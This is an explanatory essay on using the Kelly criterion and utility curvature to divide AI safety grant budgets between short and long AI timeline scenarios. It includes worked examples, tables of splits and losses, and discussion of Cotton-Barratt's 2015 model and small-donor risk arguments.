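# Kelly bet sizing for altruistic funders choosing between short and long AI timelines

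## The Kelly criterion, AI timelines and the funder's choice

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published it in 1956, and both gamblers and investors use it. Philanthropists who fund work on the safety of artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Some of the work they could fund helps only if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Other work takes a decade or more to produce results, which is too late if the AI arrives first. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and money spent preparing for one timeline is largely wasted if the other occurs, so dividing a budget between them amounts to placing bets.

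A funder choosing between short and long AI timelines could split the money in proportion to their probabilities, much as a Kelly bettor would at a racetrack, or put nearly all of it on the more promising scenario. There are also arguments for hedging more than a Kelly bettor would, for making smaller bets because the probabilities are doubtful, and for not using the criterion in grantmaking at all. These arguments all concern the size of the bets. How fast to spend an endowment is a separate question with its own literature.

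### Timelines and the grants that depend on them

Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. An AI timeline is an estimate of when it will arrive. Published forecasts differ widely, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. To choose grants, a funder usually only needs to divide those years into a few timeline scenarios, such as "soon" and "later", and give each a probability.

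Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers three scenarios in its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). In these scenarios, AI systems take over all of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches this point first, few governments have adopted much AI, and the safety field has plenty of money but no time to spend most of it well. In the 2045 scenario, China is about as likely as the United States to be leading, and the safety field has had two more decades to learn and save.

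The best grants depend on how long timelines are. A detailed plan for reducing risk with techniques that are ready today is worth most if timelines are short. Outreach to high school and college students is worth much more if timelines are long, because a student who first hears of AI safety in 2026 is very unlikely to be leading a research team by the end of 2027 but might be by 2035. Forethought makes the same point about backing candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach an influential position. The point also applies to building up AI safety research in China, which is slow work and matters more if Chinese companies catch up.

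Forethought warns that some of the slow work loses value with every year of delay, which is a reason not to fund only the urgent work now and postpone the rest until the danger of an early arrival has passed. Some grants are also useful under both timelines. A project aimed at short timelines, for example, trains researchers who can move to other problems if AI takes longer than expected.

A scenario's importance to a funder depends on its probability and on how much good a given sum would do if it came about, relative to other scenarios. Forethought calls the second factor "leverage", but "impact weight" is less ambiguous because "leverage" in finance means borrowing to invest. If $10 million would reduce risk twice as much in a world where AI comes soon as in one where it comes later, then "soon" has twice the impact weight of "later". A scenario with a modest probability can therefore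 deserve a large share of the money if its impact weight is high.

### Who the large funders are

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is probably the largest funder of AI safety work in 2026. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

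Coefficient Giving already makes a version of the choice between short and long timelines. In 2025 it set up a team, under Claire Zabel, to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams are organized by subject and hedge across timelines. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says that their own timelines have shortened, but that most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines were long. Coefficient Giving does not say in that account how much money goes to the short-timeline team and how much to the others.

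The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money but has so far given away little of it. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or one dollar for every 4,000 it held.

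That is changing. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Those sums cover medicine, jobs and community programmes as well as AI safety. The safety money is part of an "AI resilience" programme, whose head, Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The safety of AI models is one of the programme's four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Taylor describes the model safety work as including independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. The foundation also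 plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and disease together "in the years ahead", but gives no date.

More may come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In September, Stan (2026) tied the next wave of safety funding to the AI companies' stock market listings (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), and Anthropic has since listed. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, or when. Among smaller funders, the *ai safety funder bulletin* lists one that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. A funder of that size still has to decide which timeline to prepare for, though its grants barely change the total.

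### Kelly's rule for a single bet

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire never errs, the gambler should stake everything on every game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected winnings, but one wrong message wipes the gambler out, and over a long enough run a wrong message is certain to come.

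Kelly's answer was to stake the fraction of the bankroll that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets. Write p for the chance of winning, b for the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins, and f for the fraction staked. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the growth rate settles at the average of the logarithms of these two factors:

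p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly stake:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

If the result is negative, the bet is a bad one and the right stake is nothing.

For a bet with a 60% chance of winning at even money (p = 0.6, b = 1), the formula gives a stake of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20% of the bankroll. The average logarithm of the growth factor is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020, which means compound growth of about 2% per bet. After 100 bets with the expected 60 wins, $100 becomes about $750. A gambler who stakes 40% each time has about $78 left after the same 60 wins and 40 losses. The 40% stake still has a much higher expected value, since each bet adds 8% on average, against 4% for the Kelly stake, but nearly all of that expected value comes from rare runs with many more wins than expected.

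Kelly also analyzed races with several horses. If the track takes no cut and the bettor spreads the whole bankroll over the horses, the bankroll grows fastest when the share bet on each horse equals its probability of winning. Kelly noted that the bettor therefore ignores the posted odds. This version of the rule most resembles a funder's problem, with short and long AI timelines as the horses.

In a game that never ends, the Kelly bettor will, with probability one, eventually pull ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. Kelly conceded that in a game with a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

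### Log utility and curvature

Economists describe such a valuation with a utility function, U(x), which gives the value of each amount of money x. Log utility is the case U(x) = ln x. Each doubling then adds the same amount of good, so going from $10 million to $20 million is worth as much as going from $500 million to $1 billion. Because the Kelly stake maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a person with log utility would choose it even for a single bet. Long-run growth and log utility are therefore separate reasons to choose the Kelly stake, and whether either applies to a philanthropist is disputed.

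The logarithm belongs to a family of functions that differ in a single number, the curvature η (the Greek letter eta). Economists call it the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The family is

U(x) = x^(1−η) / (1 − η) when η is not 1, and U(x) = ln x when η = 1.

When the total is x, one more dollar is worth x^(−η), so η sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the total grows. At η = 0 every dollar is worth the same, and the chooser is risk-neutral, taking the option with the highest expected amount however it is spread over outcomes. At η = 1 doubling the total halves the value of an extra dollar, and at η = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. Because η is the same at every level of wealth, the best stake, as a share of the bankroll, does not depend on how rich the bettor is.

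For the bet at even money with a 60% chance of winning, the best stake satisfies (1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/η). It changes a great deal with the curvature:

| Curvature η | Value of an extra dollar after the total doubles | Best stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (linear) | 100% of what it was | 100% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 38% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7% |

Someone with a curvature of 2 therefore stakes about half the Kelly amount here. Many gamblers also stake half, a practice known as fractional Kelly, but mostly because they distrust their own estimate of the odds.

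A private gambler's bankroll is personal wealth, but a philanthropist should usually count all the money that all funders spend on the same problem. The next safety researcher hired does about the same amount of good whoever pays the salary, and that amount depends on how many researchers are already working. Small funders should therefore be nearly risk-neutral. With log utility, adding $10 million to a pool of $1 billion lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 1%.

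### Risk aversion about money and about good

A funder's utility function can be curved for two reasons. The first is financial risk aversion, which arises when each extra dollar does less good than the last. The first $50 million for a field may pay for its best researchers and most obvious projects, leaving weaker ones for the next $50 million. A funder in that position should prefer a sure $50 million to an even chance of $100 million or nothing, even if it doesn't mind risk itself, because the sure sum does more good on average.

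Moral risk aversion is aversion to risk in the amount of good done. Suppose one programme is sure to prevent 1,000 deaths, while another of the same cost has an even chance of preventing 2,200 and otherwise prevents none. A funder who counts every life equally chooses the second, because it prevents 1,100 deaths on average. A funder who chooses the first is morally risk-averse. Many philanthropists reject this attitude because they think a person's life matters as much when many others survive as when few do.

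Suppose money x produces an amount of good G(x), which the funder values at V(G). Financial risk aversion is the curvature of G, moral risk aversion is the curvature of V, and the two compound. If good rises with the square root of money, and the funder values good by its square root, then value rises with the fourth root of money. The total curvature is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 for either alone. Evidence on what grants achieve can help settle the shape of G, but it cannot settle the shape of V, which is an ethical question.

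### Grants and investments

A funder who buys shares hopes to get back more money than it put in, and can stake the proceeds again. A grant buys research, training or advocacy, and the money does not come back. Kelly's rule was made for bets like buying shares. Kelly names reinvestment of profits as an essential requirement, and gives the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week for betting and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected payoff every week, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

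Large funders make both kinds of bet at once, and their investments can also be bets on timelines. Forethought observes that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI comes soon, since a longer wait gives valuations more time to crash and rivals more time to overtake those companies. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings are a bet of this kind, and they are vastly larger than its grants. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of two other large donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also depend heavily on AI.

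### A funder with $100 million

A hypothetical funder has $100 million to divide between two kinds of grant. One helps only if transformative AI comes soon (40% probability), and the other helps only if it comes later (60%). These figures are illustrative, and real grants seldom help in only one scenario. The sum is realistic, though, and is smaller than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

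To begin with, let the two scenarios have equal impact weights, and let the $100 million be the whole pool. If the funder puts x million dollars on "soon" and the rest on "later", the expected value is

0.4 × U(x) + 0.6 × U(100 − x)

where U now stands for the value of having that much useful money in the scenario that comes about. With everything on "later", there is a 60% chance that all $100 million turns out useful and a 40% chance that none does, for an expected $60 million. With an even split, exactly $50 million turns out useful whatever happens. The certainty costs $10 million of expected useful money, and whether it is worth that price depends on the curvature of U.

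## The case for splitting money in proportion to probability

With log utility, the hypothetical funder should put $40 million on "soon" and $60 million on "later", matching their probabilities of 40% and 60%. A proportional split does the most good on average if AI safety spending has logarithmic returns, which is an empirical question.

### From racehorses to timeline scenarios

In Kelly's horse race, exactly one horse wins, and the bettor loses the money placed on the others. *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model* (Ferguson and Gilstein, 1985) gives an example with three horses. The first has a 10% chance of winning and returns $100 per dollar bet if it wins, the second has a 30% chance and returns $10, and the third has a 60% chance and returns $1.50.

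A risk-neutral bettor would stake everything on the long shot, which returns $10 per dollar on average, and would lose it all nine times in ten. A bettor with log utility puts 10%, 30% and 60% of the bankroll on the three horses. The favourite is a losing bet by itself, since it returns only 90 cents per dollar on average, but if it wins, the bettor's other two bets lose and only the money on the favourite prevents ruin. If the long shot's payout rises from $100 to $1,000, the log-utility bettor's best split stays the same.

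The odds do not affect the best split because the logarithm turns a product into a sum. If b is the share of the bankroll on a horse and o is the payout per dollar, the value of a win is ln(b × o), which equals ln b + ln o. The bettor cannot change ln o, so only ln b affects the choice.

For the funder, the horses are timeline scenarios and the bets are grants that each help in only one scenario. At a racetrack, which takes a cut, Kelly's bettor holds some money back. The funder in this example has no reason to do so, because any money unspent when the AI arrives has helped in neither scenario.

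### The formula for grants

Write pᵢ for the probability of scenario i, aᵢ for its impact weight, xᵢ for the money spent on it and B for the whole budget. With log utility, the expected good is the sum over all scenarios of

pᵢ × aᵢ × ln xᵢ

One more dollar for scenario i adds pᵢaᵢ/xᵢ to this sum. If a dollar adds more in one scenario than in another, the funder can do better by moving money to it. At the best split, therefore, an extra dollar adds the same amount everywhere, which means that xᵢ is proportional to pᵢaᵢ:

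xᵢ = B × pᵢaᵢ / (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …)

Kelly used the same mathematics in 1956 as a step towards the betting rule. In the example with equal impact weights, the formula gives $40 million to "soon" and $60 million to "later". An extra million dollars is then worth the same in either scenario (0.4/40 = 0.6/60 = 0.01). If "soon" has twice the impact weight of "later", the products of probability and impact weight are 0.8 and 0.6, and the split becomes 57/43.

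The bettor can ignore the odds but the funder has to account for impact weights, even though both describe what a dollar yields if a scenario comes about. This is because odds multiply the money inside the logarithm, while impact weights multiply the logarithm itself. If research is cheaper in the later scenario, so that each dollar buys twice as much of it, the effect is like better odds and the split stays at 40/60. If instead each doubling of research reduces risk twice as much when AI comes soon, that is an impact weight of 2, and the split changes. A funder who says that money "goes further" in one scenario therefore needs to know whether each dollar buys more research there or each doubling of research reduces risk more.

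A disagreement in the comments on *Defusing AGI Danger*, a post about choosing safety research, shows that the best split depends on whether returns diminish. The post's author thought that someone 80% confident of being in one kind of world should devote all their effort to that world, just as someone guessing random digits of which 80% are ones should guess "one" every time. Another commenter replied that research has diminishing returns. If the first hour is worth as much as the next two, and those two as much as the next four, then value is the logarithm of the hours spent and the best split is 80/20.

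Both are right about their own case. Concentrating is best when guessing digits because each correct guess is worth the same as the last, as it was for Kelly's gambler who could bet one dollar a week. In research, successive gains are seldom worth the same. The author accepted that such confidence rarely lasts and that working on other projects brings information, so over the long run about 80% of the time might go to the likelier world anyway.

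The commenter then suggested a broader rule, giving each project a share equal to its chance of being the best one, but this doesn't work in general. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of success, another has a 1% chance but would do ten times as much good, and both have the same logarithmic returns to money. Their expected value is equal at every level of funding, so an even split is best, even though the first project is about ten times as likely to be the one that succeeds. The proportional split avoids this mistake because it multiplies each probability by an impact weight.

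### Money that others have already given

The formula applies to the pool, which in the example is the funder's own $100 million. When other funders have already given, the funder should aim for a proportional split of the total. Ferguson and Gilstein solve a horse race with the same structure, where the bettor keeps the original bankroll whichever horse wins and a winning bet adds to it. The best bets then no longer match the probabilities, because the bettor is adding to money that is already there, and how much to add depends on the odds. In one of their examples, four horses with chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 10% receive 27%, 37%, 32% and 4% of the money.

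Suppose other funders have spent $60 million on "soon" and $40 million on "later". The new $100 million brings the pool to $200 million, which a 40/60 split divides into $80 million and $120 million. The funder should give $20 million to "soon" and $80 million to "later". Someone with only $1 million to give should put all of it on "later", which would still be far short of its share.

### How the split changes with curvature

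For a curvature η other than 1, an extra dollar in scenario i is worth pᵢaᵢ/xᵢ^η. Making this equal across scenarios gives the general rule:

xᵢ is proportional to (pᵢaᵢ)^(1/η)

The table shows the split of the $100 million between "soon" and "later", in millions of dollars. The curvature of 0.375 comes from a model of global health grants.

| Curvature η | Equal impact weights | "Soon" has twice the weight |
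| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (linear) | 0/100 | 100/0 |
| 0.375 | 25/75 | 68/32 |
| 0.5 | 31/69 | 64/36 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40/60 | 57/43 |
| 2 | 45/55 | 54/46 |
| 3 | 47/53 | 52/48 |

At low curvature, modest differences in probability or weight lead to very unequal splits. At high curvature, the funder divides the money almost evenly whatever the probabilities, mainly to avoid having too little in either scenario.

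*Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) derives the best bets on horses for the same family of utility functions. The best strategy puts some money on every horse that could win if the bettor's curvature is above zero, and everything on one horse only if it is zero or negative. Similarly, a funder whose returns diminish in this way, even slowly, should give something to each scenario, although the smaller share can be tiny at low curvature. If "soon" has a 10% probability and the curvature is 0.375, its share of the $100 million is only about $300,000.

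Under their formula, the odds affect the split unless the curvature is exactly 1. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much research in the later scenario. At a curvature of 0.5, the split between "soon" and later moves from 31/69 to 18/82, because the funder favors the scenario where money buys more. At a curvature of 2, it moves from 45/55 to 54/46, because the funder cares most about the scenario with the least research, and "soon" now needs more money to get the same amount.

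As with a single bet, the percentages don't depend on the size of the budget. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) cites a result by Bellman and Kalaba that no other reasonable utility function gives a best strategy that stays constant in this way.

Another advantage of log utility is that the share for "soon" doesn't depend on how finely the funder divides the rest of the future. Suppose the funder splits "later" into two scenarios, with probabilities of 35% and 25%, that each need their own grants. With log utility and equal weights, "soon" still gets 40%. At a curvature of 2 its share falls from 45% to 37%, and at 0.375 it doubles from 25% to 50%. A risk-neutral funder goes from giving "soon" nothing to giving it everything, because it is now the most likely single scenario. These changes are correct if the two later periods need entirely different grants. But the boundary between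 periods is usually a matter of convenience, so it is awkward for a large part of the budget to depend on it.

### What a wrong split costs

Moderate errors in the probabilities do little harm to a proportional split. The loss from an error depends on relative entropy, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) says relative entropy is usually used to measure the inefficiency of approximating one distribution with another.

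Write qᵢ for the best share of the budget for each scenario and bᵢ for the share it actually receives. The relative entropy D is the sum of

qᵢ × ln(qᵢ/bᵢ)

The divergence D between the two splits is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Bleuler and colleagues show that a bettor who divides the bankroll wrongly loses exactly D of growth per race. For a funder with log utility, a budget B with the wrong split does as much expected good as a budget of B × e^(−D) with the right one, so the wrong split wastes a fraction 1 − e^(−D) of the budget.

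For an even split when 40/60 is best, D is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.020. The funder wastes the equivalent of about 2% of the budget, or $2 million. The same calculation for other splits gives:

| Actual split (soon/later) | Relative entropy | Equivalent waste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 0.020 | 2% |
| 40/60 | 0 | 0% |
| 30/70 | 0.023 | 2% |
| 20/80 | 0.105 | 10% |
| 10/90 | 0.311 | 27% |
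| 1/99 | 1.175 | 69% |

For small errors, the waste grows with the square of the error, so an error of five percentage points wastes about a quarter as much as one of ten. As the share of money given to "soon" approaches zero, the waste approaches 100%, because the logarithm of zero is negative infinity and a scenario with no money therefore counts as infinitely bad. This extreme is unrealistic because some money will nearly always reach that scenario from other funders or from grants that are useful in both. The 27% waste for a 10/90 split is more informative, though it also assumes that nobody else is contributing.

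The same table shows how much a funder loses by misjudging the probability. A proportional funder who believes "soon" has a 50% chance, when 40% is the better estimate, splits the money evenly and loses 2%. A risk-neutral funder who believes the chance is 51% puts everything on "soon", so the expected amount of useful money at the better estimate is $40 million instead of a possible $60 million. If news raises the estimated probability of "soon" from 45% to 55%, the proportional funder moves $10 million, while the risk-neutral funder moves the whole $100 million.

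The funder may also be wrong about the curvature, but this mistake is expensive only when returns hardly diminish. If the true curvature is 0.375, a 40/60 split wastes the equivalent of about 2% of the budget compared with the ideal 25/75. The waste is about 1% if the curvature is 2, and just under 3% if it is 3. At a curvature of zero, the 40/60 split produces $52 million of useful money on average instead of $60 million, a loss of 13%.

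These losses are small partly because 40% and 60% are close. If the probabilities are 10% and 90%, a proportional split wastes about 6% at a curvature of 0.375, but 20% at a curvature of 2 and 49% at a curvature of 3. The losses at the two higher curvatures are large because the split gives "soon" far too little. A funder who is unsure of the curvature therefore loses little by splitting proportionally when the probabilities are as close as 40% and 60%, but may lose much more when one scenario is much less likely and returns diminish steeply.

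### Grants that help under both timelines

A grant that helps under both timelines, such as one for urgent research that also trains people (Forethought's example), may be less useful under each timeline than a grant designed for that timeline alone. The funder needs to know how much less is acceptable.

At the best split, an extra dollar on a dedicated grant adds the same amount, λ, whether it goes to "soon" or to "later". A dollar on a shared grant that is 60% as good as a dedicated one in each scenario adds 0.6λ for each, or 1.2λ in total. With two scenarios, a shared grant is therefore better than a dedicated one if it is more than half as good in each. It is also better if it is 90% as good in one and 20% as good in the other, since only the sum has to exceed 100%. With three scenarios, a shared grant breaks even if it is a third as good in each.

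The test works for any curvature above zero, provided the money is already split in the best way for that curvature. A risk-neutral funder who has put everything on "later" needs a higher standard. For that funder, a dedicated dollar is worth 0.6 and a shared dollar is worth its quality in each scenario, so the shared grant has to be more than 60% as good as a dedicated one.

Shared grants can take up much of a budget if there are enough of them. Suppose the $100 million funder can find any number of grants that are 55% as good as dedicated ones in both scenarios. With log utility, the best plan is to spend about $89 million on these and $11 million on grants dedicated to "later". This plan is worth about $49 million of dedicated grants if AI comes soon and about $60 million if it comes later. The purely dedicated split provides $40 million and $60 million, so the shared grants add the equivalent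 of $9 million to "soon" without reducing the amount for "later". If shared grants are at least 60% as good as dedicated ones, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on them.

A grant can be useful under both short and long timelines, which considerably weakens the dilemma. A funder who first sorts every proposal into "soon" or "later" may reject one that is second-best for each timeline but best overall.

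### Cotton-Barratt's estimates from 2015

A proportional split is a rule for dividing a pool of money, but funders usually decide where to add money in a field where others are already active and more will arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this decision for AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He defined "soon" as human-level artificial general intelligence within 20 years, or by about 2035, and "later" as 20 to 70 years away. He left out the possibility that it would take more than 70 years.

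His main argument is that less work will go into the problem if AI comes soon, because there will be fewer years to work on it and the world will have had less time to notice it. If returns diminish, an extra unit of work does more good in that case. Also, only people today can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will have a chance to prepare for a late one.

In the first of his two models, the value of extra work on a problem is the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of all the resources that it receives before the deadline, a view that Cotton-Barratt defended in a series of posts on research priorities. One extra unit then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is that total. He also includes a factor n for the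 relevance of work done now, because it is easier to see what will be useful for AI that is close. With S for "soon" and L for "later", the ratio of the two values is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The total resources are upside down in this formula because a dollar matters less where more money will be spent. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute for their guesses:

| Quantity | Guesses | Median |
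| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, soon ÷ later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources by the deadline, later ÷ soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at AI coming soon was about three times as valuable as work aimed at AI coming later, even though AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later.

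The two kinds of work would be equally valuable if r(S)/r(L) were 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33, that is, if the later problem received three times the resources of the early one. The median guess was that it would receive ten times as much. By that guess, the early problem was getting less than its proportional share, even though that share was small.

This first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the work on each problem grows exponentially from what has already been done. If a funder raises the total so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher ever after. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so the large future resources of the later problem no longer count against it. All that matters is how big an increase a dollar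 buys, and a dollar buys a bigger percentage increase on the problem with less work behind it:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where h is the work done so far. The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so that work on the later problem is about half again as valuable. The result reverses because money for the later problem has decades in which to attract more money and people, where in the first model those decades only diluted it.

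Cotton-Barratt thought both models unrealistic and expected the truth to lie between them. Growth can't stay exponential for ever, and he noted that assuming exponential growth favours the later problem. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical one in the other. He also concluded that work on the later problem should aim mainly at attracting further work. He found only weak support in the models for moving more effort towards "soon".

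Part of his case for doing so was psychological. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, people who prepare for that will look foolish 99% of the time, and it is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem a waste. He expected this to deter people from working on the early scenario even when the expected value was high, although he also saw an argument that people would be drawn to it because they like close, concrete problems.

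The guesses are too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Multiplying the lowest guess for each quantity in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. The relevance and resource figures each came from five people who had not discussed them. A project proposal published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, described a plan to improve the estimates by combining existing forecasts, historical evidence and expert judgement into one joint probability distribution.

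Cotton-Barratt also warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns "was doing quite a bit of work". With his median estimates, the factor of 10 for total resources becomes 10^η for a curvature of η. At a curvature of 0.375, that factor is 2.4, and the value ratio in the first model falls from 3.3 to 0.8, which favours the later problem. The two kinds of work are equally valuable at a curvature of about 0.48. At a curvature of 2, work on the early problem is 33 times as valuable as work on the later one.

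These numbers reflect what one group of researchers thought in 2015, when Cotton-Barratt wrote that "almost everyone agrees" AI was much more likely to come later. More than half of his 20-year "soon" period has now passed. If the two scenarios were equally likely and his other medians stayed the same, the first model would favour "soon" by a ratio of 15 and the second by a ratio of 3. But the other medians are just as old, and spending on AI safety has grown enormously since he collected them.

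## The case for larger and more concentrated bets

A proportional split is best for a pool of money with logarithmic returns, but most funders control only a small part of the pool, so they can often act as if they were risk-neutral. They can accept long odds for a large enough payoff and put everything on one scenario. People in effective altruism first made this argument about careers and investments. It also applies to AI timelines, but there the best grants depend on what other funders are doing.

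### The small-donor argument

Carl Shulman made an early version of the argument in 2012 in *Salary or startup?*, an 80,000 Hours article about a software engineer who is thinking of leaving Google to found a company. He took his numbers from Robert Hall and Susan Woodward's study of thousands of American startups with venture capital. A founding team's shares ended up worth $9.2 million on average, but two thirds of the teams got less than $1 million. The most successful 13% of companies produced more than 90% of the total.

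Hall and Woodward also calculated the guaranteed sum that would be worth as much as this gamble. It is the full $9.2 million for a risk-neutral team, but falls to $2.0 million at a curvature of 1, $0.9 million at 2 and $0.6 million at 3. People who want the money for themselves have good reason to be cautious, since a second house adds much less to their lives than the first, but a donor who buys ten vaccines can protect ten children. Shulman concluded that a donor can often treat a gift of $1,000 as no better than a one-in-ten chance to give $10,000, as long as the gifts are small relative to the cause.

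Under log utility, a donor can ignore risk only if its bets are small relative to total funding. Suppose other funders provide $1 billion. A one-in-ten chance of adding $100 million is then worth 4% less than a sure $10 million, and a one-in-ten chance of adding $1 billion is worth 27% less than a sure $100 million. A donor with a few million dollars can ignore the difference, but Coefficient Giving can't.

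*Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (Christiano, 2013) starts from the same argument but identifies a weakness in it. Donors' investments tend to rise and fall together, so a small donor often loses money just when the whole pool is shrinking. Christiano still thought altruists should take more investment risk than most people, because he expected the returns to most charitable causes to diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns do.

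In *When should altruists be financially risk-averse?* (2013), Brian Tomasik advised donors to large charities that can keep expanding to be roughly risk-neutral and give everything to the one with the highest expected value. For small, new charities, he advised donors to be risk-averse and spread their donations. The first grant can decide whether a project survives, and the first people it hires are usually the best. If few people are willing to fund a project, even a small donor may provide much of its money. A $200,000 grant, for example, is negligible next to all AI safety spending but may be most of a new research group's budget. Tomasik also pointed out that donors who try several projects learn which ones work, which gives even risk-neutral donors a reason to spread their money.

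He guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, since he would struggle to find hundreds of charities as good as the first few. If the utility function has constant curvature, those ratios imply a curvature of about 0.17 and 0.10, respectively. With probabilities of 40% and 60% and equal impact weights, a funder in that range would give "soon" only 2% to 9% of the money. But this is one donor's guess about charities in general, and returns to AI safety spending may diminish faster.

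### Bankman-Fried's thread on Kelly

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give his fortune away, used the small-donor argument against the Kelly criterion in a 2020 Twitter thread. Constantin quotes and criticises the thread in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*. In one of Bankman-Fried's examples, a person with $100,000 can bet once on an event that has a 10% chance of happening and pays 10,000 times the stake.

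The Kelly stake is 0.1 − 0.9/10,000, or just under 10% of the $100,000 bankroll, about $10,000. Even a much larger payoff would hardly change it, because the fraction staked under Kelly never exceeds the probability of winning. A risk-neutral bettor would stake the whole bankroll, for an average return of about $100 million.

Bankman-Fried wrote that he would stake about $50,000, half of the bankroll. He described his utility as closer to linear than logarithmic, because he was giving his money away and the world's problems could absorb trillions of dollars. He kept the other half because someone who loses everything can't take the next opportunity. Without that reason, a $50,000 stake would imply a utility curvature of about 0.76, which is closer to logarithmic than linear.

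For a donor with $100,000, the argument reaches the right conclusion but uses the wrong number. The donor's stake should depend on how much money other people provide for the same problem, not on the cost of solving it. If utility is logarithmic in the size of the pool, the Kelly stake for this bet is about 10% of the pool. Once the pool is larger than about $1 million, that is more than the donor has, so the donor should stake everything.

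Overestimating how much money others have for a problem is dangerous for a very rich donor. Suppose a donor has $10 billion and everyone else together has $1 billion for the same problem. With log utility for the pool, staking the whole $10 billion at even money beats not betting only if the chance of winning is above 79%. If the donor wrongly assumes that others have $1 trillion, a 50.2% chance will seem to be enough.

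In an April 2022 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, told Bankman-Fried that staking $10 billion to win either $20 billion or nothing would be "madness" for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He thought the world had at least $100 billion worth of good things to fund.

Constantin replies that returns aren't necessarily linear just because problems are expensive. A donor with $2,000 may buy twice as many mosquito nets as one with $1,000, but a gift of $1 billion changes the organisations that receive it, and few of them could spend it on more of the same work. Bankman-Fried's foundation supported many small, new organisations, for which the first grant usually matters most.

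Constantin also rejects Bankman-Fried's main example of risk-taking, his decision to start FTX, which he gave a 20% chance of success. Founders often accept worse odds for their own benefit, so nobody needs to be risk-neutral or altruistic to make the same choice.

### Filling the gap in the pool

Startups succeed or fail partly independently of one another, so some donors' gains can offset others' losses. But grants that bet on short or long AI timelines all depend on when advanced AI arrives, so a small funder has to consider how other funders have divided their money between the two.

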